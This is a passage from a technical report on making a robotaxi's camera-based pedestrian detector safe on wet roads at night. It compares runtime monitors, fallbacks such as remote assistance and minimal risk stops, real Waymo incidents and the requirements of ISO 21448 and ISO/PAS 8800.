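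A third approach uses activations, the values that the detector computes internally before producing its output. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, record the activations, and train a second network to recognise the patterns that accompany errors. *LFA* (2026) counts an image as an error if any real object in it lacks a matching box. Earlier monitors learned to predict the detector's average score for the image, which can hide a single missed object. *TRIM* tracks activations over several frames to predict current and imminent misses. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which layers to monitor, and the best choice varies by dataset.

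Consistency checks look for contradictions in the output. For example, a pedestrian detected in the middle of the road in one frame should not be gone in the next. Checks can also compare channels. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that runs the detector on images from two cameras and flags any difference in the results as a possible miss. On the wet crossing, the detector would probably miss the same person in both images, so the monitor would find no difference.

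Finally, engineers can train a classifier to recognise a weakness they already know about.

### Confident mistakes on familiar images

A weak slice can be well represented in the training data. If the taxi company has thousands of images of wet roads at night, an autoencoder trained on them will reconstruct a new one accurately. The detector can then miss a pedestrian in an image that the monitor rates as normal. Retraining the detector on extra images can make this worse if the autoencoder is trained on them too, because it would be less likely to flag the remaining misses.

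Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by whether they detect wrong outputs, because a model can handle unfamiliar input correctly and still make errors on familiar input.

Detecting unfamiliar input can be a poor way to detect a network's wrong answers. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) tested two detectors of unfamiliar input on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The test included photographs with altered brightness. Its figures imply that the monitor based on an autoencoder flagged 57% of the network's wrong answers, but also 45% of its right ones. The other monitor used the network's own internal features and flagged 23% of both, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

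A detector's internal values may look normal while it misses someone, so monitoring activations may not catch the error. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares the detector's features with those of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained separately from the detector. Its monitor learns directly from examples of missed people, and a mismatch between the two sets of features can reveal an error. For the taxi, this could help with pedestrians whom the camera recorded but the detector missed, though it could do little for those who left no trace in the image.

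### A monitor for a known slice

Once the company has found the slice, its monitor only has to recognise failures within that slice, rather than every possible failure. The company can collect crossings on wet roads at night, run the detector on them, label each as a detection or a miss, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Ferreira and colleagues suggest monitors for particular regions of the input could be more effective than general ones, but say nobody had yet explored this for machine learning.

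The nearest published example concerns known kinds of image damage. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) started with a network that read German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They added haze and blur, at five levels each, to 4,110 test images, which gave 25 datasets and 102,750 images in total. They then measured the network's accuracy on each dataset and assigned the dataset to a driving mode.

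| Accuracy of the sign reader | Driving mode | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Normal | 15 |
| 40–70% | Limited top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over or stop | 3 |

A second network identified which mode applied from a single image with 92% accuracy. The test images had the same artificial haze and blur, at the same levels, as the training images, so the result does not show how accurate the monitor would be in real fog. Different versions of the same photograph probably appeared in both sets.

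The labels matter even more for the taxi. Vardal and colleagues label conditions by average accuracy, and the taxi's detector finds 95% of pedestrians on wet roads at night. A monitor with a 70% threshold would rate the whole slice as normal, while one with a 99% threshold would raise an alarm on every wet night, as an ODD monitor would. The company has to label each encounter separately to distinguish the 10 dangerous ones from the 190 harmless ones.

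Training a monitor to recognise the detector's misses takes examples, which are scarce. Ordinary driving yields 10 misses per million km, so collecting 100 would take 10 million km. On a test track, it would take about 2,000 crossings, or 200 hours at ten runs an hour. The company could speed this up by concentrating on the clothing and lamps that cause most misses, but the monitor might then recognise only misses of those kinds. The examples should also come from images that the detector has not trained on, because a detector makes fewer and possibly different mistakes on its own training images.

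### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin and colleagues propose three measures for comparing monitors. Let S be a score for how safe the events after a prediction are, and M a score for how much of its task the vehicle completes. Averaged over all test cases,

safety gain = S(detector with monitor) − S(detector alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect detector) − S(detector with monitor)

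availability cost = M(detector alone) − M(detector with monitor).

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the detector alone, so comparing them shows how much of that hazard the monitor removes.

The simplest scoring sets S to 0 if the detector is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and to 1 otherwise. It sets M to 0 if the detector is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and to 1 otherwise. Suppose the taxi's monitor flags 80% of the detector's misses in time and raises a false alarm in 1% of encounters where the detector works. The measures on wet roads at night are then as follows.

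| Measure | Calculation | Value per encounter | Per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 5% × 80% | 0.04 | 8 misses flagged |
| Residual hazard | 5% × 20% | 0.01 | 2 misses not flagged |
| Availability cost | 95% × 1% | 0.0095 | 1.9 false alarms |

The two remaining misses cause 0.02 collisions per million km, which is exactly the company's target. The taxi therefore meets the target only if it handles every alarm safely. It would exceed the target if it still hit one pedestrian in every few hundred flagged encounters, or if its reactions to false alarms caused crashes.

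### The number of false alarms

The table counts false alarms only within the slice. If the monitor runs all the time and its false-alarm rate is 1% everywhere, the taxi's 10,000 encounters per million km produce about 100 false alarms, against 8 correct ones in the slice. Even if it also flagged all 9.8 misses elsewhere, about 85% of its alarms would be false.

The company could switch the monitor on only when it is dark and the road is wet, which would cut false alarms to about two. The monitor would then depend on the taxi detecting those conditions. If the taxi detected them in 90% of the encounters, the monitor would be on for 9 of the 10 misses and flag 7.2 of them. The remaining 2.8 misses would cause 0.028 collisions, which is above the target.

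A monitor also runs when no pedestrians are nearby. For every million km it drives, the taxi spends 1,250 hours on wet roads at night, at an average of 40 km/h. At ten frames a second, that is 45 million frames, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would mean 450,000 false alarms. Many would fall within the same few seconds, but the taxi still could not respond to them all. A company comparing monitors should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate per kilometre or per hour.

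Guérin and colleagues measured the effect in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with a camera-based detector, and they repeated the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. Their monitor raised an alarm if the image lost contrast or if detection boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

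| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and gave a false alarm in about 9% of the correct frames. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80 percentage points. Each run had 220 frames, so even a modest false-alarm rate per frame made at least one false alarm very likely. A car that drove on after a false alarm would lose less time. The safety result is slightly optimistic because the simulated car could stop instantly.

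False alarms can reduce safety as well as waste time. In another of their experiments, a monitor checked emergency landing zones for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when zones were assessed individually, but only about a third when the assessment was based on where the drone finally landed. Sometimes it rejected a safe zone when no other was available. Stopping a taxi in a fast lane because of a false alarm could be a similar mistake.

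Vardal and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. They warn that people may otherwise ignore the monitor or turn it off. But waiting leaves less distance to stop, since a vehicle at 30 mph travels almost 7 metres in half a second.

### A monitor that created a weak slice

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case (a structured argument with evidence) for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera-based detector checks whether it is a pedestrian. If the detector finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image, and the car brakes only if it is similar enough to the autoencoder's training data.

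The monitor guards against "ghost braking", or braking for something that is not a pedestrian. It runs only after a detection and can only cancel braking, so it cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector has missed.

The team tested the system on 208,884 simulated images of figures and shapes that it had not used in training.

| Result on the test images | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
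| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Miss rate within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Misses of the male figure | 54 | 2,600 |
| Misses of the female figure | 74 | 87 |

The monitor removed 93% of the false detections but raised the miss rate at close range about seventeenfold. More than 90% of the extra misses, counted over all distances, involved one figure, a construction worker who was the only man in these images. The training images had shown a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual dress. The autoencoder probably rejected the worker because he looked different from them.

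The system still met its requirements, which allowed a miss rate of 7%. It braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, but the vehicle hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 to 20 metres ahead. Borg and colleagues had to switch the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell people from cylinders at that range. The tests used a simulated country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, so the problem would probably be harder in a city.

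### Recent results and warning time

Two newer monitors did better, also in simulation. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, turned a safety rule into a small program that checks the detector's output. The rule requires anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per run, with 95% confidence.

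The 94% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined failures by the same rule that the monitor checks. In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule also applies only once the detector has found a pedestrian. The monitor can catch the failure when the detector loses someone in a moment of glare, as happened in one run, but not when the taxi's detector never finds someone in dark clothes.

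In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) monitor the whole driving system instead of the detector alone. Their monitor learns to predict collisions from signals passing between parts of the driving software. They then search for scenarios in which the monitor is wrong and retrain it on them. With false alarms in 5% of safe frames, it recognised up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than competing monitors. The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds ahead.

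At a steady 30 mph, the taxi covers 38 metres in 2.8 seconds and 56 metres in 4.2 seconds. Under Vassilev and colleagues' assumptions, it needs 51 metres to stop on a wet road, including the distance it travels in the one second before the brakes act. A 2.8-second warning would be just enough only if the brakes acted immediately. Half of all warnings also come later than the median. An alarm that comes too late for the taxi to stop can still reduce the impact speed, but the taxi's 80% should include only alarms that come in time to prevent the collision.

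### The monitor's own safety argument

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that research does not yet show which monitors work well enough for safety-critical use. Studies use different tests and reach conflicting results. An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers found several methods disappointing, despite good results in the original papers. There is also no established way to combine monitors or to work out how perception errors affect the safety of a whole vehicle.

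A learned monitor is another network that may have weak slices of its own, so the company now has a second component that it must prove safe.

One reply is to keep the monitor simple. Engineers can check Yang and Wang's program against its rule, and it uses less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needs. But a correct program can still enforce a rule that is too weak, as the statue showed. Kaakai and Raffi report that, in an independent test on 11,000 images, simple brightness and blur checks for weld inspection flagged 90–100% of the badly degraded images, but 21–32% of the alarms were false. The test did not measure whether the checks detected the inspection network's mistakes.

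The monitor needs to flag only 80% of the detector's misses, whereas a detector working alone would have to find 99% of the pedestrians. But to pass the test, the monitor must flag 14 misses in a row, just as a second sensor would have to catch 14 in a row. This saves little driving unless the company stages the crossings on a test track. Even a monitor that flags 95% of misses would have only about an even chance of passing. The company would also have to repeat the test after retraining the detector, because its misses would change.

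The most useful reply is to limit what the monitor can do. Kaakai and Raffi report design principles from French industry, including that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the system it checks and should not itself create an unacceptable risk. A monitor that uses the taxi's camera cannot fully satisfy the first of these, but it can come closer to satisfying the second if its alarms can only make the taxi more cautious. If such a monitor fails to raise an alarm, the taxi is left with the same 10 misses as before. SMIRK's monitor, by contrast, could cancel braking for a person the detector had already found. The company then has to show how many misses the monitor flags in time and how much harm its false alarms cause.

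## Falling back to a driver, remote help or a stop

An alarm from the perception monitor protects nobody until the taxi changes how it drives. That change is the fallback.

A fallback needs a trigger, which can come from the ODD monitor when the road gets wet after dark or from the perception monitor when the detector seems unreliable. If neither raises an alarm, the taxi drives on at full speed, however good its fallback is. A fallback therefore completes an ODD restriction or a monitor but cannot replace either.

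### Five forms of fallback

| Form | Who drives afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed or function | The automated system | The detector is as weak as before |
| Takeover request | A person in the car | People need several seconds to take over |
| Remote assistance | The automated system, with advice from an operator | The answer can be late or wrong |
| Remote driving | An operator, over a radio link | The link can be slow or fail |
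| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The automated system, until the car stops | The car may stop in a dangerous place |

The manoeuvre in the last row is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has stopped. Brettin and colleagues argue that a car that only brakes, without analysing its surroundings, is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The taxi has no driver, so it cannot use a takeover request. Many private cars with automated functions can.

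### Speed, delay and stopping distance

Every fallback has a time budget:

detection time + decision time + manoeuvre time < time to the hazard.

For a stop, distances are easier to compare, because a braking car covers less ground each second. If a car travels at speed v, brakes at a rate a and needs a time t for detection and decision, then

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the distances are as follows.

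| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 24.1 m | 31 m |
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 15.4 m | 21 m |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 8.7 m | 13 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 3.9 m | 7 m |

Suppose the taxi's detector doesn't find people in dark clothes on a wet road until they are 20 metres away. At 50 km/h, the taxi would hit them at about 34 km/h, but at 30 km/h it would stop 7 metres short of them. Slowing down makes up for a short detection range, as long as the detector finds the person at all.

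Waiting another half second to confirm an alarm would raise the total stopping distance at 50 km/h to 38 metres. A slippery road adds more distance than that wait. At the braking rate of only about 2.4 m/s² that Vassilev and colleagues assumed for such a road, a car takes 47 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even without the extra half second.

Slowing to 20 km/h would also double the time the taxi spends driving on wet roads at night, from 1,250 to 2,500 hours per million km it drives, but the company would not have to cancel those trips.

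### Handing over to a driver

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds, possibly because their drivers were testing the cars and watching the road.

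The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because some drivers take much longer. Experiments often allow 7 seconds, which Liang and colleagues consider too short for many real situations. They propose adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time so that the driver can understand the scene and complete the manoeuvre. In the studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. The total is 8.65 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 120 metres. A much longer warning does not help, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

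When fog thickens over several minutes, a car that measures visibility has time to request a takeover early and keep driving until the person is ready. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a driving-simulator study with 30 participants, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react, and visibility did not significantly affect that time. They still had less road to react in when they could not see far, so the car has to request the takeover before the fog is dense.

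When the car misses a single pedestrian, the driver does not have that much time to take over. At 50 km/h, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds travels 38 metres before starting to steer or brake, while a car that brakes automatically after half a second stops within 31 metres. If the car has reason to suspect that someone is ahead, it should brake first and involve the driver afterwards.

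If the car does not detect a problem, it sends no takeover request, and even a driver who is watching may not step in. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes two test-track experiments. In the first, drivers supervised an assistance system, and an obstacle appeared without any warning from the car. A third of them reacted late or not at all and crashed, and keeping their hands on the wheel made no difference. In the second, drivers did not have to supervise, but the car sent a takeover request shortly before the obstacle became visible. All of them took over and none crashed. The experiments differed in more than the request, so they do not isolate its effect.

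*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers in similar tests crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. The two works probably share some data, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. That evidence suggests that drivers who trust a system may see a hazard and still expect the car to handle it.

### Advice and driving from a distance

The taxi has no driver, but a remote operator can help it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes its agents as advisers to a system that keeps control of the car. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the operator probably takes longer to understand the scene than the signal takes to arrive.

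Remote advice therefore suits cars that have already stopped or can wait. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked on its own before it hit a child. NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency number after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Advice can also be wrong when there is time to think, as it was when the agent in the Austin case answered "No" about the school bus.

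How often cars need this help is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to say. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. One agent can cover that many cars only if they need help at different times.

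On 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars needed remote help at the same time after a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from a remote agent first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the surge in requests created a backlog. Waymo told the state regulator that cars wait at the junction until an agent answers, and that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area.

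City officials cited nearly 1,600 Waymo stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Video showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. San Francisco told the regulator of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. In one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

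Rain after dark could do the same to the taxi company, because it reaches many taxis within minutes. If 43 taxis send requests to one agent at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last taxi waits 21 minutes.

In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes the car. The best evidence on it is *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), which followed 25 trainees over 14,292 km in Las Vegas, with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of trainee errors, about once every 78 km. In 104 of these cases, the likely result was a minor traffic violation or another road user having to react without an emergency manoeuvre. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car. Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km.

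*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) covers 14 drivers over 24,222 km on Vay's remote-driving system. Two of the three researchers worked at Vay. The drivers' braking and steering became smoother until they had about 600 km of experience.

Both Las Vegas studies excluded rain and night, so they cannot show how well remote drivers would cope in the taxi's weak slice. A remote driver also sees the road through cameras, and may recognise a pedestrian the detector misses but not one who doesn't show up in the image.

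Delay limits the speed of remote driving. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that the car took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command, and describes its system as safe only below 20 km/h. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

If the link fails altogether, the car needs its own fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that calls a remote driver when it reaches the edge of its ODD. If the connection then drops, the remote driver can no longer steer and the automated system is in conditions it was not built for. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system in the car can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. On a wet road at night, the taxi's system would have to do so without relying on the weak detector.

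### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car cannot run anyone over, but other vehicles can hit it. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports the simulation mentioned earlier, in which a remotely driven car loses its link and brakes in front of another car. The simulation used about 186,000 starting situations from recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road and two models of how the following driver reacts. Collision rates were high whenever the front car braked substantially and immediately. These results show that such crashes are plausible but do not estimate how often they would happen on real roads.

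The driver behind has no warning that the taxi will brake, because neither a lost connection nor a false alarm from the taxi's perception monitor is visible from outside. Gentler braking gives that driver more time to react, but it also takes the taxi closer to anyone who really is ahead.

The danger continues after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine how a car leaves a minimal risk condition. They list nearly 30 reasons for entering one, from power failure to flash ice, and compare stops in a traffic lane with stops on the shoulder. On a motorway, the shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, and a stop in a live lane is generally not considered safe. In towns, the difference in speed between a stopped car and other traffic is smaller, and drivers are more used to stationary cars.

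Moving the car again is also risky. The link can drop halfway, a damaged car can swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a parked car to move. An operator may therefore have to choose between two unacceptable options. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding places where that could happen from the ODD, even if the car could drive there well. Their ranking rests on judgement, partly from brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and includes no measured risks.

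By that reasoning, the taxi company might exclude tunnels. A car that stops in a tunnel blocks a lane, there may be no shoulder to pull onto, and remote help may not be able to connect. Hans and colleagues report that Vay's system often avoids tunnels because the connection is unreliable there.

The taxi also needs a rule for when to set off again. If it stopped because the road was wet, the road may stay wet all night. If it stopped for a possible pedestrian, the reason for stopping ends once that person has crossed, but the detector that missed the person cannot confirm that they have.

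A ride in Atlanta in May 2026 shows how the search for a safe place can go wrong. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper AJC, was in a Waymo car during the storm that led the company to suspend service there. The car tried to pull over for safety but got stuck in a flooded church car park, and an agent reversed it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out on its own. It then got stuck under a bridge, in the lane with the deeper water, and an agent reversed it again.

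The app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes. A car with a human driver collected Knudsen after about 20 minutes. The trip, which normally took 20 minutes, had lasted two and a half hours.

Pulling over was a sensible response to the storm, but the storm also made it unreliable, because the car had to recognise water to choose a place to stop. The taxi has a similar problem. When it pulls over on a wet night, it moves towards the kerb, where pedestrians stand, while relying on the detector that misses them.

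### The taxi's remaining misses

The taxi's monitor flags 8 of the 10 misses per million km on wet roads at night. If the fallback handles 90% of these alarms safely, 7.2 misses become harmless. Of the other 2.8, the fallback mishandles 0.8 and the monitor never flags 2. Together, these 2.8 misses would cause 0.028 collisions per million km, which is above the company's target of 0.02.

The target allows two misses, so the share of cases flagged times the share of flagged cases handled safely must be at least 80%. The table shows the remaining misses.

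| Misses flagged in time | 80% handled safely | 90% handled safely | 100% handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At 90% for both, the remaining misses cause 0.019 collisions, which leaves a margin of 0.001 for any harm from the fallback. If one stop in 10,000 ends in a collision, as with the taxi's exits from its ODD, ten stops per million km use up that margin. The monitor's nine correct alarms and roughly two false ones in the slice exceed that number. The taxi could avoid some of these stops by slowing to 20 km/h at the first alarm and stopping only if the alarm persists, since it needs only 7 metres to stop from that speed.

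## What the safety standards say about each option

The road-vehicle standards cover all five of the taxi company's options and set requirements for each, but the company decides which to use.

### The documents and what they bind a company to

ISO 21448 is the most relevant standard because it covers harm from systems in which nothing is broken. ISO makes only the opening pages of current editions public, so the examples below come from the 2019 edition. The contents list and definitions of the 2022 edition show what changed.

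ISO wrote the 2019 edition mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance, where a person still drives or supervises, and warned that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. In 2022, ISO extended the scope to all levels of automation and added a clause on what companies do once a system is in service. The taxi company needs the newer edition because several of the 2019 examples end with a driver taking over.

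Only the objectives in the 2019 edition are binding. A company can claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it has achieved them. ISO describes methods for doing so but accepts equivalent ones.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 to AI. ISO explains that each project needs its own assurance argument, a structured case backed by evidence, because the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. A team that retrains its detector should not expect the document to set a fixed number of images or test encounters. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

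Two other documents, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, deal with automated vehicles as a whole. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers departures from the ODD and degraded operation, but developers choose the technical means. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is specific to automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to vehicle-level work under documents such as ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083.

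### Duties that come with every option

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 covers changes to a function that is not yet safe enough. Its objectives in the 2019 edition are for the company to identify and assign measures, estimate their effect on the intended function, and improve the specification accordingly.

The estimate should include side effects, such as the service lost to a restriction, unnecessary braking caused by a second sensor, or extra misses on dry roads after retraining.

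ISO recommends that the specification list every performance limitation and its countermeasure. The taxi's specification would then mention the misses on wet roads at night even if the company stopped driving in those conditions. ISO also expects carmakers and their suppliers to cooperate in finding limitations, so the camera's supplier would take part.

ISO recommends checking which other functions need retesting after a change, since a new version can cause hazardous behaviour in functions that nobody meant to alter. For example, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses after a software release in August 2025. On every release, engineers should also retest any trigger that produced potentially hazardous behaviour in earlier tests. They may narrow the tests if they can justify it, but for a production release they have to document the complete testing, including the parts the change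 did not affect.

By that guidance, the wet night crossing would stay in the taxi's test programme whichever option the company chose.

### Retraining

ISO classes better recognition algorithms as "system improvement" in the 2019 edition and "system modification" in the 2022 edition. In the 2019 edition's annex on training, ISO warns that machine learning can introduce systematic faults, for example through bias in the collected data.

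The annex describes training as a loop. The team collects data from test tracks, simulation and ordinary driving, labels it and checks the labels. The team then trains the model and tests whether its misses and false detections on the training data are within limits. If the model fails, the team collects more data or changes the training.

A model may pass a test by relying on coincidences it has learned. For example, a detector could learn to find pedestrians on wet roads by their umbrellas. ISO therefore suggests a second test on data that the team has collected and labelled separately. It also recommends searching the whole process for gaps, including in the routes, driving conditions, vehicles and drivers that the data cover.

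ISO/PAS 8800 has a full clause on datasets, covering everything from requirements and safety analysis to maintenance. Its clause on operation groups retraining with re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, so a retrained detector is a new release that needs approval, even if the company changed only the training images.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 separates the AI from the vehicle around it. Engineers derive safety requirements for the whole vehicle function and pass some of them down to the AI system. If tests reveal errors, the engineers look for the root cause and then change the AI's requirements, the model, the dataset or the development process.

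Skoglund and colleagues give three reasons why an AI system may be unable to meet its requirements: suitable data are hard to find, the model does not generalise well enough to new conditions, or there is too little evidence that it complies. The problem then goes back to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. They can make the AI's task easier by restricting the operating conditions, adding different sensors or algorithms, or building in redundancy.

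The taxi's first retraining is such a case, because the detector reached a miss rate of 2% instead of the required 1%. The company could relax the detector's requirement to 2%, but then another part of the system would have to deal with half of the detector's misses.

That 1% came from the target of 0.02 collisions per million km, and the calculation is simple for the taxi only because its three factors are given. Werling and colleagues criticise the standards for giving little help with this step. They find ISO 21448 vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a requirement for one component, and point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the component requirement is already known.

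### Restricting the ODD

In the 2019 edition, ISO describes three degrees of functional restriction. "Authority" here means how far the system may intervene in driving.

| Restriction | ISO's example |
|---|---|
| Of the function in particular situations | Lane keeping does less when the car cannot clearly detect the lane |
| Of authority in particular situations | Low afternoon sun blinds the camera, and the system continues with less authority, using radar and other sensors |
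| Of overall authority | A snowstorm blinds all sensors, and the system asks the driver to take over |

The sun and snow examples combine several options. When the sun blinds the camera, the car can continue only because it has a second sensor and a way to detect that the camera has stopped working. In the snowstorm, the restriction leads directly to a fallback.

Low sun is also easier to handle than the taxi's problem, because a simple check can detect the poor image from a blinded camera. On a wet road at night, the taxi's camera still produces a usable image, and the detector finds 95% of the pedestrians.

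ISO classes an ODD exclusion as a functional restriction, but it classes recognising that the car is leaving its ODD as system improvement. A company that excludes wet nights therefore has to provide both the rule and a way to recognise when it applies. Recognising this is easy for some restrictions. In another of ISO's examples, a large item sticks out of the boot during automatic parking, and the remedy is to allow automatic parking only when the boot is closed.

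The 2022 definition of the ODD includes the state of the driving system, such as its speed, computing capacity and sensing capability, so limiting the taxi to 20 km/h on wet nights would also change its ODD. ISO/PAS 8800 has a corresponding subclause for the model on refining the definition of its input space, which is the range of inputs it is meant to handle.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, shows how a company can overlook an unreliable ODD monitor. The paper analyses a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads and relies on the car's perception to identify those roads. If perception wrongly accepts a road, the car prompts the driver to let go of the wheel on an unsuitable road.

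The analysis under ISO 26262 put this hazard in the lowest class, which requires only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. The analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same hazard could cause severe injuries and required an assessment of the residual risk. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend setting the monitor to reject a road when its result is uncertain and checking its results with a different kind of sensor.

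The advice suits the taxi because reflections could cause errors in both its detector and its operational design domain monitor. However, a stricter monitor would also cancel more trips on dry nights.

### Adding sensors

ISO lists better sensors, new mounting positions and "diverse sensor technology" among the system improvements. Two of its examples show how a second channel can help.

In the first example, a detector classifies a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian but then discards the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. An emergency braking system with its own sensors and processing reduces the danger. In the second, a town has painted a picture of a child on the road to make drivers slow down, and the camera system misclassifies it as a real child. A radar, or an analysis of how the image moves as the car approaches, can prevent false braking.

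The skateboarder benefits because one channel can brake even when the other detects nothing, whereas in front of the painting one channel prevents the other from braking. Letting the taxi's second sensor prevent braking would be dangerous on wet nights, because requiring both channels to agree nearly tripled the misses.

The 2022 definitions distinguish a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with an insufficiency in another element. The taxi's detector has a single-point insufficiency. Adding a second sensor and a rule to brake when either sensor detects an obstacle would make it multiple-point.

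ISO's 2019 test methods include verifying independence and analysing the sources of dependent failures. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors missed none, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. If the car brakes when at least two sensors detect someone, and the sensors fail independently, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 91,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, so the assumption of independence replaces 99% of the testing.

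Combining the sensors can also introduce a new weakness. ISO notes that a system may lack robustness in the rules of thumb it uses for sensor fusion.

### Monitoring

For monitoring, the 2019 edition lists detecting sensor disturbances, followed by a warning and reduced operation. ISO also tells designers to consider wrong outputs that a subsystem reports with high confidence, because the system may already ignore those with low confidence. The taxi's misses are high-confidence wrong outputs rather than sensor disturbances.

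ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A company that trains a monitor to protect against its detector's errors therefore needs an assurance argument for both the monitor and the detector. According to the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, the measures named in an annex include handling unfamiliar data, calibrating confidence and monitoring a changing environment.

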